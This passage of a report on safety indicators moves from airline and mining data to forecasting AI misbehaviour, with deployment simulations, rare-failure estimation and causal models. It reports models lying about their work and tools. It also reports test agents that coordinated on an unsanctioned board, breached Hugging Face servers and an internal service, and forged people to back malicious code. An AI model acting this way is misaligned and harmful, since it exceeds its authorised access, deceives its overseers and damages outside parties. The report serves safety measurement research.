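Airlines with more nonfatal events had a slightly lower Q, when it should have been higher if minor events predicted deaths. The correlation became more negative as the events became more serious: −0.10 for incidents, −0.29 for accidents, and −0.34 for serious accidents, which exclude events such as turbulence injuries and collisions at the gate.

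These correlations are weak evidence that nonfatal events are a sign of safety. There were few major airlines. With ten, for example, a correlation would have to reach 0.63 in either direction to be statistically significant. The death rates were also mostly noise. Over the longer period from 1987 to 1996, the country's largest established airlines had 15 domestic accidents in which passengers died. USAir's death rate was about five times that of the others, but Barnett and Wang calculated that if all the airlines were equally safe, one of them would still have so large a share about 11% of the time by chance. In the previous decade, USAir's rate had been about a fifth of the others'.

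When an outcome is noisy, even a perfect indicator can correlate weakly with it. If only a tenth of the variation in the airlines' death rates came from real differences in risk, an indicator that measured the risk exactly would be expected to correlate with those rates at only about 0.32. If all the airlines were equally safe, there would be no differences to predict. Barnett and Wang concluded that nonfatal events do not help to measure an airline's current safety. The data support only the weaker conclusion that nobody had shown that they help. Past deaths were hardly a better predictor. American Airlines had no fatal accidents on domestic flights from 1987 to 1996, but it had one from 1997 to February 2000. No passengers died on USAir in that later period.

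Researchers can avoid this noise by choosing outcomes that happen more often, but they then learn about less serious events. In *Leading and lagging*, Payne, Bergman and colleagues (2010) studied safety climate, which is how employees perceive their employer's safety policies and practices. They surveyed 7,728 employees at 62 sites of a manufacturer that handles hazardous chemicals, and compared the answers with incidents in the year before and the year after. The best predictor was whether employees agreed that their site did a good job of routine housekeeping. Agreement correlated at −0.44 with minor fires and explosions in the following year, and at −0.42 with the more serious of two levels of environmental release.

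Most of the other questions predicted very little. Five of the study's 144 correlations between survey answers and later incidents are statistically significant, fewer than the roughly seven that chance alone would produce. All five are in the expected direction and involve only two of the twelve questions, so some may well be real. Answers about housekeeping were also related to incidents in the previous year, which suggests that employees' opinions partly reflect past events at their site.

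Payne and colleagues left out the most severe incidents, such as those causing more than $150,000 of property damage, because they were too rare to analyse. At the next level of severity, there were only about six fires and explosions in the year after the survey, and their correlation with housekeeping was −0.08.

The formula from the opening section shows how much the number of events matters. Suppose an indicator divides each set of systems into two groups with equal exposure. The last column gives the smallest difference in risk between the groups that researchers would have about an 80% chance of detecting.

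| Outcome | Events | Detectable difference in risk |
|---|---|---|
| Years in which a mine had at least one death | 413 | 1.3 times |
| Crashes of any severity in the 100-Car study | 69 | 2 times |
| Years in which a mine had more than one death | 21 | 4 times |
| Fatal domestic accidents on the largest US airlines, 1987–1996 | 15 | 5 times |
| More serious fires and explosions after the safety survey | About 6 | More than 10 times |

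The mining study could detect a small effect because it had 413 fatal years, and it is the only one of these studies with enough deaths for a reasonably precise test. Its result is mainly about miners who died one at a time, because 392 of those years had a single death. The 2010 disaster at the Upper Big Branch coal mine, which killed 29 people, counts as one event, the same as the death of one worker in a gravel pit. Mine inspectors can use near misses as modest evidence about where the next miner is likely to die. To predict an explosion as large as Upper Big Branch, they would need separate evidence that the incidents they count could lead to one.

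## Using minor harms from deployed AI as test outcomes

AI developers have no catastrophes to compare their indicators with, but they can use their models' minor misbehaviour as an intermediate outcome, a less severe harm that is common enough to test an indicator. For example, a developer can forecast how often a new model will lie about its work, release the model, and check whether the forecast was right. OpenAI published a test of this kind in June 2026.

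Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe a method called deployment simulation in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, cut each one off after a message from the user, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, then grades each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of replies it flags is the forecast. After release, the researchers run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the two rates.

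Eleven of the categories cover harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine are mostly kinds of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying information removed. It excluded business accounts, Codex (OpenAI's coding tool) and other companies' software that runs on OpenAI's models, so the main results apply to ordinary chat.

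The outcome here is a flagged reply, whether or not it harmed anyone. Because the same grader produces both the forecast and the outcome, its mistakes can cancel out when the two are compared. If it missed half of all lies both before and after release, the forecast could match the outcome exactly while both were half the true rate.

### The forecasts for GPT-5.4

Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. People were already using the model by then, but the team did not look at the outcomes until the next day, so it could not have adjusted the forecasts to fit them. The study's forecasts for two earlier models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, were entirely retrospective.

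The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, as flagged replies per 100,000:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting completed work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needlessly asking for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
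| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Across all three models, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

These figures are less impressive when compared with a simple forecast that nothing will change. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates. Both are high because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others, which OpenAI already knew.

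The researchers had registered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat the no-change forecast, but the data did not support it. They scored each forecast by how probable it made the observed counts. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). An earlier version of this comparison was more favourable to the simulation, partly because someone had copied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7. The researchers corrected the mistake and reported that it had favoured their method.

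The simulation did better in the categories that changed most. Its forecast was closer than the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the other 9. Developers care most about large changes, but they learn which categories changed only after release. The researchers also selected those 11 categories by the size of the change, so the no-change forecast had to be wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in each.

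A fairer comparison is with the tests OpenAI already used, which covered nine categories of harmful content with real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Over three releases, 13 rates in those categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%) and the older tests predicted 7 (54%). Three of the older tests' six misses concerned extremism, where they found no unsafe replies from any model and so predicted no change. It is fair to count these as failures, since a test that never finds unsafe replies can't detect an increase in them. Without those three changes, the simulation was right on 9 of 10 and the older tests on 7.

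The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The actual rate was 21 times the forecast, and the simulation predicted a large fall when the rate in fact tripled. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the real environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. They have since fixed what they think was the main cause, but only forecasts for later models can show whether the fix was enough.

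They also searched about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 for new kinds of misaligned behaviour and found none. They concluded that any new kind occurs in fewer than 0.00286% of replies. At that rate, the sample would contain 20 cases on average, with only a 0.5% chance of fewer than ten. The conclusion assumes that the search always detects a behaviour that appears ten or more times, and that there are at most ten new kinds to find. The only evidence for the first assumption is that, in retrospect, the search would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model that introduced it.

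This limit is far too high for most catastrophes. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. OpenAI describes the method as a complement to targeted tests for rare, severe failures.

### Conversations that do not look like tests

Models can often tell when someone is testing them, which makes their good behaviour hard to interpret. Williams and colleagues measured this by asking GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behaviour as real use or a test. It classified 5.4% of the real conversations and 5.1% of the simulated ones as tests. For conventional tests, including standard coding and mathematics problems, the figure was at least 98.9%.

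A separate monitor looked for reasoning about oversight, such as how a grader would judge the answer. It found this in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.08% of simulated ones, compared with 62% of runs in tests for scheming and 76% of runs in tests for cheating.

Simulated conversations seem real because everything before the last reply comes from a real conversation. But real conversations rarely give the model an opportunity to do serious damage. A tester who wants to see what the model would do with one usually has to invent it, and the model may notice that it is invented.

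Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots. An agent is a model that works through a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. If an unreleased agent used real tools during the simulation, it could cause the harm that the researchers were trying to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. When the imitating model had access to the original session and the code as it was at the time, a model trying to pick out the real session did no better than chance. This is evidence that the simulation is realistic, but we still need to know whether forecasts for agents come true.

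### The same test with public data

Outside researchers can't see private ChatGPT conversations, so *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) repeated the simulation with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Five OpenAI models each wrote new replies in about 100,000 of these conversations. The researchers compared the rates of 19 categories of misbehaviour in these replies with the rates in real use.

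The correlation was 0.65, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That is accurate enough to separate common failures from very rare ones, but not to tell whether a new model lies half as often as the last. WildChat preserved some of the differences between models: within each category, the WildChat ranking of the models and the real one had an average correlation of 0.57.

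For the six categories most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools and claiming to work in the background, Sheahan and Carroll report prediction errors about 37 times as large as in the other categories. This figure is hard to compare with their average error of 3.6 times across all eight categories of misalignment, since six of the eight are the agentic ones. The two figures must be different kinds of average, and a few very large errors may account for most of the larger one. But predictions for the agentic categories were also significantly worse on a second measure designed for rare events.

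The public data worked worst for agents, which are the systems that can do the most damage. WildChat is a poor guide to them because its conversations are old and short. About two thirds of those in the sample had no more than two messages from the user.

### Agents that reached real systems

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that agents under test had taken unauthorised action against outside people and organisations. These events are more serious than a false claim about a calculator, so they would be better outcomes for testing an indicator of catastrophe if there were enough of them.

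The largest incident was the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing agents on hacking tasks that they were supposed to solve separately and without internet access. Between 10 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

OpenAI let two investigators from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research work on its premises for a total of six days (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). In a post with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July, the period OpenAI had asked the team to examine. Because the agents shared discoveries and copied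 each other, the attack counts as roughly one event, not 1,200.

Precursors had appeared weeks earlier. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to the hacking tests, but on-call staff advised that the tests did not need to be stopped. A second alert on 5 July revealed that agents had taken control of an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses it knew about, and restarted the tests on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or did not act on.

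There were leading indicators too, but OpenAI measured them only afterwards. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents had probed the systems around them and communicated with each other without authorisation at increasing rates during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. As with the rise in spills at Texas City, one case can't show whether these rates predict a break-in.

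OpenAI says its current monitor of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but no such monitor was running on these tests. The claim is plausible, but it is weak evidence that the monitor would catch the next incident, because OpenAI used hindsight while investigating this one to make its monitoring better at spotting the kinds of behaviour involved.

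One possible indicator is whether any of OpenAI's models had solved a task before the incident. They had never solved 198 of the 898 hacking tasks, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Some of this difference may be due to exposure, since an agent that can't finish its task has more time to look for other ways to succeed. And because the agents shared one board, all the data come from a single incident. Still, a tester could use the finding by removing impossible tasks or watching them more closely.

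The figures also depend heavily on the conditions in which a model runs. In a test that OpenAI built after the incident, models could be over 100 times less likely to compromise OpenAI's infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. A rate from the hacking tests would therefore greatly overstate the risk from the same model in ChatGPT.

AISI's incident comes with a clearer denominator. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise, of which 10 included unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions:

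| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to vouch for it. The project's maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

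Chance would produce a difference this large between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol only about 2% of the time if the runs were independent, but they were not. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. AISI had also given the agents internet access, switched off the developers' safety filters, and in some runs set a task that seemed impossible to solve as intended. AISI says it cannot yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

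AISI had not expected anything this severe, and no indicator had predicted it. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. Even if Mythos 5 is more prone to this behaviour, the comparison is a poor test of an indicator, because one that ranked the two models at random would have a 50% chance of putting Mythos 5 first.

### Incident databases

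A larger collection of incidents could help. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor already collect them, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that reporting to such databases is voluntary and that the databases don't work together. Data on how people use AI models are also limited, and often come from surveys or from what companies choose to publish.

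The reporting rate and the exposure behind a count from these databases are therefore both unknown. Suppose that reported incidents double in a year while use of AI triples. Reported incidents per use then fall by a third. If the share of incidents that people report also rises from 10% to 20%, the actual number of incidents has not changed and the true rate per use has fallen by two thirds. If that share instead falls far enough, the same counts could mean that AI has become more dangerous.

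Reporting probably changed in 2026. In August, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) described a growing number of disclosures. AISI is now auditing its past tests for similar behaviour it may have missed. If it finds some, the count for earlier months will rise because AISI looked harder.

To test an indicator, researchers would also need to know which model caused each incident and which safeguards were on. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigations to establish these facts and whether the behaviour can be traced to particular training runs. A database of such investigations would be much more useful than a longer list of news reports. Even a database without them can reveal kinds of failure that nobody had thought to test for.

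### From minor harms to catastrophe

Deployment simulation has some predictive validity for common misbehaviour in chat, especially when a rate changes a lot. But this is little evidence that it could have predicted the attack on Hugging Face. The main forecasts concern a single reply in an ordinary conversation, while the attack involved many agents working together for days in an internal test. None of the 20 categories is unauthorised access to a computer, so even perfect forecasts for all 20 would not have covered the break-in.

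Sheahan and Carroll found one result that might connect common failures to severe ones. They had 15 models from four developers reply to 10,000 WildChat prompts, and used another model to flag any reply it considered misaligned. They compared the resulting ranking with scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented scenarios that tempt them to deceive people or undermine oversight. Both methods put 53 of the 55 pairs among the 11 models they shared in the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.97.

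The two methods may agree because models that behave badly in everyday chat also behave badly when the stakes are high. Sheahan and Carroll also offer a more cautious explanation, that Petri's overall score may depend largely on common failures, such as making up facts or following instructions poorly. Both methods would then measure a model's general quality. Sheahan and Carroll say they don't know which explanation is right. Scores on both methods also followed a similar trend over time, so the models' release dates may account for some of the agreement.

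Common failures can dominate an overall score. In the GPT-5.4 data, four kinds of dishonesty make up 72% of the summed rates for all 20 categories, while extremism makes up 0.3%. If extremist replies tripled, the total would rise by only 0.6%. Researchers could test the cautious explanation by recalculating Petri's scores from only its most severe scenarios and checking whether the two rankings still agree.

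Minor failures don't all rise and fall together. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, 13 of the 20 failure rates went up and 7 went down. Lying about tools more than tripled, while needless requests for confirmation fell by more than half. Anyone who believes that minor and major failures have common causes, as safety managers have long believed about accidents, therefore has to specify which minor failure should predict which catastrophe.

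Break-ins by agents are a more promising intermediate outcome than false claims in chat, because they involve some of the abilities that a catastrophe might require. But even if a bad reading on an indicator meant ten times the risk, a test would need nine independent break-ins. The 19 actions and 1,200 agents in these reports come from only two episodes. An investigator of the Hugging Face attack, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot and possibly the last we will get.

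## Estimating rare AI failures in controlled experiments

Break-ins by AI agents are too rare in practice to test an indicator, but researchers can run a language model under the same conditions as often as they can afford. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and calculates a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the chance of that exact answer, however small. Nobody can do the same calculation for a reactor or an airline, but with a language model it lets researchers learn from answers the model never gives.

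When failures are rare, counting them is often not enough to show whether training made a model safer. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) gives the example of a small model, Qwen3-8B, that was further trained to write code that does not leak a secret through its running time. Two thousand runs usually contain no failures, either before or after the training. By the rule of three, each failure rate is then below about 0.15% with 95% confidence, but we can't tell whether the training helped. It took a few hundred thousand runs to show that it did.

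### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

A few queries are far more likely than others to make a model misbehave, and they often account for much of the risk. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used a small set of test queries to forecast how dangerous the riskiest query in a much larger set would be. It defines a query's elicitation probability, p, as the chance that the model's answer shows the behaviour in question. A query with p of 1 in 10,000 and one with p of 1 in 10 million would both look safe in most tests, but the difference between them helps predict how high p will get in a larger set.

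The method converts each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory, which traffic researchers use to extrapolate from close calls to collisions, suggests that the highest scores follow a simple pattern:

ln(share of queries scoring above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit this straight line to the ten highest scores and extend it to the score that only one query in n would exceed. This amounts to assuming that ξ is zero in the traffic formula.

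If we write p as 10⁻ᵏ, the line implies that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the riskiest query's k by the same fraction. Suppose that among 1,000 test queries, the tenth riskiest has k = 6 (one in a million) and the riskiest has k = 4 (one in 10,000). The fraction is then two thirds, so we would expect the riskiest query to have a k of about 2.7 among 10,000 queries and 1.8 among 100,000, where the model would misbehave in about one of every 60 answers to that query.

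The forecast is sensitive to luck. If the riskiest test query had been about three times as dangerous, a line through the same two points would predict one failure in 16 answers instead of one in 60. If it had been a third as dangerous, the line would predict one in 340. Fitting the line to ten points reduces this sensitivity but does not remove it.

For their main test, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They usually measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but leaves out other ways of giving the same information. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

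Across all the sizes they tried, 72% of the estimates were within a factor of ten, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. These figures imply that the other 28% missed by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 3,000. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight line. A developer deciding whether to release a model has good reason to prefer the straight line, because it errs on the high side.

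They also forecast the chance of at least one failure when a model answers n queries once each:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The chance of at least one failure across many queries can be high even if each query is very unlikely to cause one. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a failure, there is a 63% chance of at least one. These forecasts were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

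In a smaller but more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and checked them for a telltale word. Their forecasts for up to 10,000 queries were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, compared with about 3 for forecasts that assumed the riskiest query already tested would remain the riskiest. In another test, models answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, and the forecasts were again fairly accurate. But a model's choice between two written options is weak evidence of what it would do as an agent with real tools.

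All these tests drew the small and large sets of queries from the same source. Real users may ask different things, and attackers change their queries when the first ones fail. The tests also covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of queries. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue to much larger deployments, but nobody has checked whether it stays straight over the millionfold increase from 1,000 queries to a billion.

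### Making failures frequent and correcting back

Importance sampling starts with an altered version of the model that fails more often. Researchers count the altered version's failures, but give each one a weight to correct for the alteration. If P(x) is the original model's probability of giving answer x, and Q(x) is the altered model's, the estimated failure rate from n answers is

(1/n) × Σ P(x)/Q(x)

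where the sum covers only the answers that are failures. Suppose the original model fails once in 10,000 answers, and its failures take two forms:

| Form of failure | Original model | Altered model | Weight, P/Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.006% | 10% | 0.0006 |
| B | 0.004% | 0.001% | 4 |

A thousand answers from the altered model will contain about 100 failures of form A, which contribute 100 × 0.0006/1,000, or 0.006%, to the estimate. This is correct for form A. Form B has a 99% chance of not appearing, and the estimate is then 40% too low. If form B appears once, it adds 4/1,000, or 0.4%, and the estimate is about 41 times the true rate. The method is right on average over many repetitions, but someone who uses it once will probably underestimate the risk.

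Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied importance sampling to five models with public weights, using 313 harmful requests from a standard test. For most requests, their estimates agreed with counts from 10,000 ordinary answers, but they needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. They could estimate failure rates near 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers, whereas 500 ordinary answers would contain no failures about 95% of the time.

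Their counts also show how a quick indicator compares with a more thorough test. The table gives the share of requests that led to at least one harmful answer. For the single answer, the model always chose the most probable next token.

| Model | One answer per request | 10,000 answers per request |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
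| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The test with one answer per request ranked the models in the same order as the thorough test, apart from one tie. This is some evidence that an indicator based on common failures can predict rarer ones, although there were only five models and both tests used the same requests. The single-answer test was a poor guide to the size of the differences between models. Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4 differed by only 0.6 percentage points with one answer per request but by almost 37 points with 10,000.

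The chance of a harmful answer also depends heavily on the exact wording of a request. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective at producing harmful answers. For Llama-3.1-8B, they estimated that one request had about a 1 in 8 million chance of producing a harmful answer, while its most dangerous rewording had a 28% chance. A precise estimate for one wording may therefore be a poor guide to how the model will respond to real users.

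The experiment used a random 30% of the rewordings to predict the highest risk among the rest. If F is the share of queries with a failure probability no higher than some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new queries has a failure probability above it is 1 − Fⁿ. The predictions were close to the observed results. But with 25 rewordings of each request, a random split would put nearly every request in both parts, so the experiment mainly tests the method on new wordings of familiar requests.

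### Following the failure rate back down

Reichherzer and colleagues make a series of altered models in which they progressively reverse the effect of safety training. They number these by strength, α, and find a range over which the logarithm of the failure rate rises in a roughly straight line. If the rate at strength α is P(α) and the slope of the line is s, the rate at a lower strength β is approximately

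ln P(β) = ln P(α) + (β − α)s

For example, a model might fail 10% of the time at strength 4, with the rate estimated to fall fivefold for each step down. Five steps down, that gives a rate of 0.0032%. If the rate actually falls sixfold per step, it is only 0.0013%, so a modest error in the slope makes the estimate 2.5 times too high.

Reichherzer and colleagues estimate the slope from failures at a single strength, instead of counting failures at several. The failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all failing answers, so the slope of its logarithm is the average slope of those answers' log probabilities, weighted by each answer's probability. Likelier answers already appear more often in a sample of failures, so a simple average over the sample estimates this weighted average. They calculate each answer's slope from the model's token probabilities.

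They tested this method on 41 failure rates for short pieces of code, all from versions of Qwen3-8B. Each estimate used 1,024 runs that a program checked for failures, plus unchecked runs to choose the strength. Of the 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of a direct count, at rates down to a few in 100,000. This makes it possible to compare two models that would both show no failures in an ordinary test. The direct counts were also uncertain. The smallest was five failures, which is compatible with a true average from about 1.6 to 12.

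The same runs also provide an importance sampling estimate. The table compares the two methods on five of the harder coding tasks. A value of 1 means perfect agreement with the direct count. The first column gives the share of real failures that also appeared among the altered model's failures.

| Real failures also seen in the altered model | Straight-line estimate ÷ direct count | Importance sampling ÷ direct count |
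|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 0% | 0.86 | 11 |
| 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 99% | 1.16 | 1.02 |
| 100% | 1.52 | 1.05 |

Importance sampling works well when the altered model fails in the same ways as the original. Otherwise, its estimate can be off by a factor of 75. An auditor cannot tell whether the two models fail in the same ways without the direct count that the method is meant to replace. A large gap between the two estimates is a useful warning, but in the third row both are far too low.

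### Checking estimates near one in a billion

Researchers would need about 100 billion runs to measure the rate of a one-in-a-billion failure by counting, with a standard error of 10%. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) avoided this by choosing events whose true rates they could calculate. In most cases, the event was that a particular token appeared somewhere in a short text. At each step of an ordinary run, until the token appeared, the researchers recorded the probability that it would come next. The sum of these probabilities, averaged over many runs, equals the true rate, so every run provides information even if the token never appears.

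They then tested a form of importance sampling that trains the altered model for each event. For 60 events with rates between one in 10 million and one in a billion, on average across events, 95% of estimates fell within a factor of about 15 of the true rate. Each estimate needed only 128 runs, but the training beforehand took 38,400. The models were also small. GPT-2 Small, used for these 60 events, has about 120 million parameters.

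Yang and colleagues do not claim that an unusual token is a realistic safety failure. They describe constructing realistic, rare and verifiable test events as a separate research topic. They also warn that a sample can look consistent even when it has missed whole routes to the failure, because those routes add nothing to the measured variation.

Researchers can instead split a rare event into more common steps. If a run has to pass nine levels to fail, and one in ten of the runs that reach each level passes it, the failure rate is one in a billion. Researchers start with many runs, keep those that pass the first level, make varied copies of them, and repeat the process at the next level. They don't have to assume that the levels are independent, because they measure the pass rate at each level only among runs that passed the previous one. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper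 Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) develops a version that works on a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text.

They also examined how to score such estimates. One common score is

ln x + 1/x − 1

where x is the estimate divided by the true rate. An estimate ten times too high gets a penalty of 1.4, one ten times too low gets 6.7, and an estimate of zero gets an infinite penalty. Earlier researchers avoided the infinity by first adjusting the estimates with the help of the true rates, which nobody would know in practice. Parulekar and Liu's score keeps the penalty for zero finite and lets the user choose how much worse it is to underestimate.

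The way errors are scored can change which method performs best. On very small models, a newer method did about as well as or better than an older one when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. The older method, which tends to overestimate, could do better when underestimates counted much more. That weighting seems more appropriate for a possible catastrophe, but a method could then score best by exaggerating every risk.

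### Guaranteed bounds

None of these estimates comes with a guarantee. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) calculate limits that have one, on the probability of failure for one prompt at a time. Their upper limit is a standard confidence limit, which after n answers without a failure equals 1 − 0.025^(1/n), or about 3.7/n. This is slightly looser than the rule of three because the method uses part of its 5% error allowance for a lower limit.

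The main contribution is a lower limit on the total probability that the model gives a harmful answer. A search program looks for harmful answers and adds up the model's exact probabilities of giving them. The total includes every harmful answer, so the sum for those the program has found cannot exceed it. If the program searches badly, the limit will be low but still correct, and further searching can only raise it.

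In tests on four prompts, the lower limits on the failure rate ranged from zero to about 0.00013%, and the upper limits from 4% to 28%. For one prompt and setting, the true rate could have been anywhere between 0.00004% and 5%. The upper limits were loose partly because Nazeri and colleagues allowed only 1,000 tokens per test, enough for about 11 to 95 answers. Ten thousand answers without a failure would have lowered the upper limit to 0.04%.

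A guaranteed lower limit on the failure rate can refute a developer's claim that a failure is impossible or rarer than some threshold. It cannot support a claim that a model is safe, because that requires an upper limit, and a guaranteed upper limit still depends on many ordinary runs. Both limits also depend on the check used to classify answers as harmful, which in most of these tests was a short list of words.

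### From unsafe outputs to catastrophes

Before estimating a failure rate, researchers have to define the failure. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) makes this the first stage of its method. It demonstrates the method by estimating how often a tiny model trained on children's stories writes text that is very hard to read, as measured by a standard readability formula. There is no such formula for measuring whether a model has helped to cause a catastrophe. A tester who had defined failure as giving dangerous chemical information could have estimated its rate perfectly without foreseeing that agents would attack Hugging Face.

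Estimates are harder to check when the failure is more realistic. Yang and colleagues could verify rates near one in a billion for a single token. Reichherzer and colleagues verified rates of a few in 100,000 for insecure code, and Angell and colleagues about one in 10,000 for harmful answers.

Rare failures are even harder to estimate for agents, because agents produce long sequences of actions. Importance sampling weights each run by a product over all its tokens. If the original and altered models' probabilities differ by 1% on each token, always in the same direction, the weight changes by a factor of about 21,000 over 1,000 tokens, and a few runs can dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues tested only single replies from models that do not reason before answering, and propose simulating the user to extend their method to conversations. Their method also requires access to a model's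 parameters, so outsiders could not use it to check a developer's closed model.

Even an exact failure rate would only measure how often a model produces unsafe outputs. If a coding model writes an exploitable flaw once in 100,000 attempts and people use it 10 million times a day, it will produce about 100 flaws a day. Most may be caught in review or end up in programs that nobody attacks, but one could end up in a power grid's control software. In the notation for minor incidents and major accidents, these experiments can estimate the number of incidents, but not q, the average number of major accidents per incident.

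## Causal models in place of outcome correlations

Engineers can estimate q, the average number of major accidents per incident, without waiting for a major accident. They split the path from incident to accident into steps and measure each step separately. For example, they can measure how often a reactor's emergency generators fail to start even if no reactor has melted down.

A causal model is an explicit account of these steps, with a probability for each. If a hazard arises f times a year and must pass n steps to become a catastrophe, the expected number of catastrophes a year is

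f × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where each p is the probability of a step given that all the earlier ones have happened. Suppose we have an indicator that accurately measures p₂. Doubling p₂ doubles the risk, as long as the other numbers stay the same, so the indicator is valid because of its place in the chain. The evidence for it comes from tests of generators, software or people, which fail often enough to count.

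The argument fails if the catastrophe can also happen by a route that isn't in the model. It also fails if improving one step makes another worse, much as a drug can improve a surrogate endpoint and still increase deaths.

### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree starts with something going wrong and branches forward at each point where a safeguard may work or fail. A fault tree starts with a failure and works backwards to its possible causes. It joins causes with AND where all are necessary and with OR where any one is enough. If two independent causes have probabilities a and b, the probability of the failure is ab with AND and 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b) with OR. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, trace the first large-scale use of both trees to a US study of reactor safety published in 1975.

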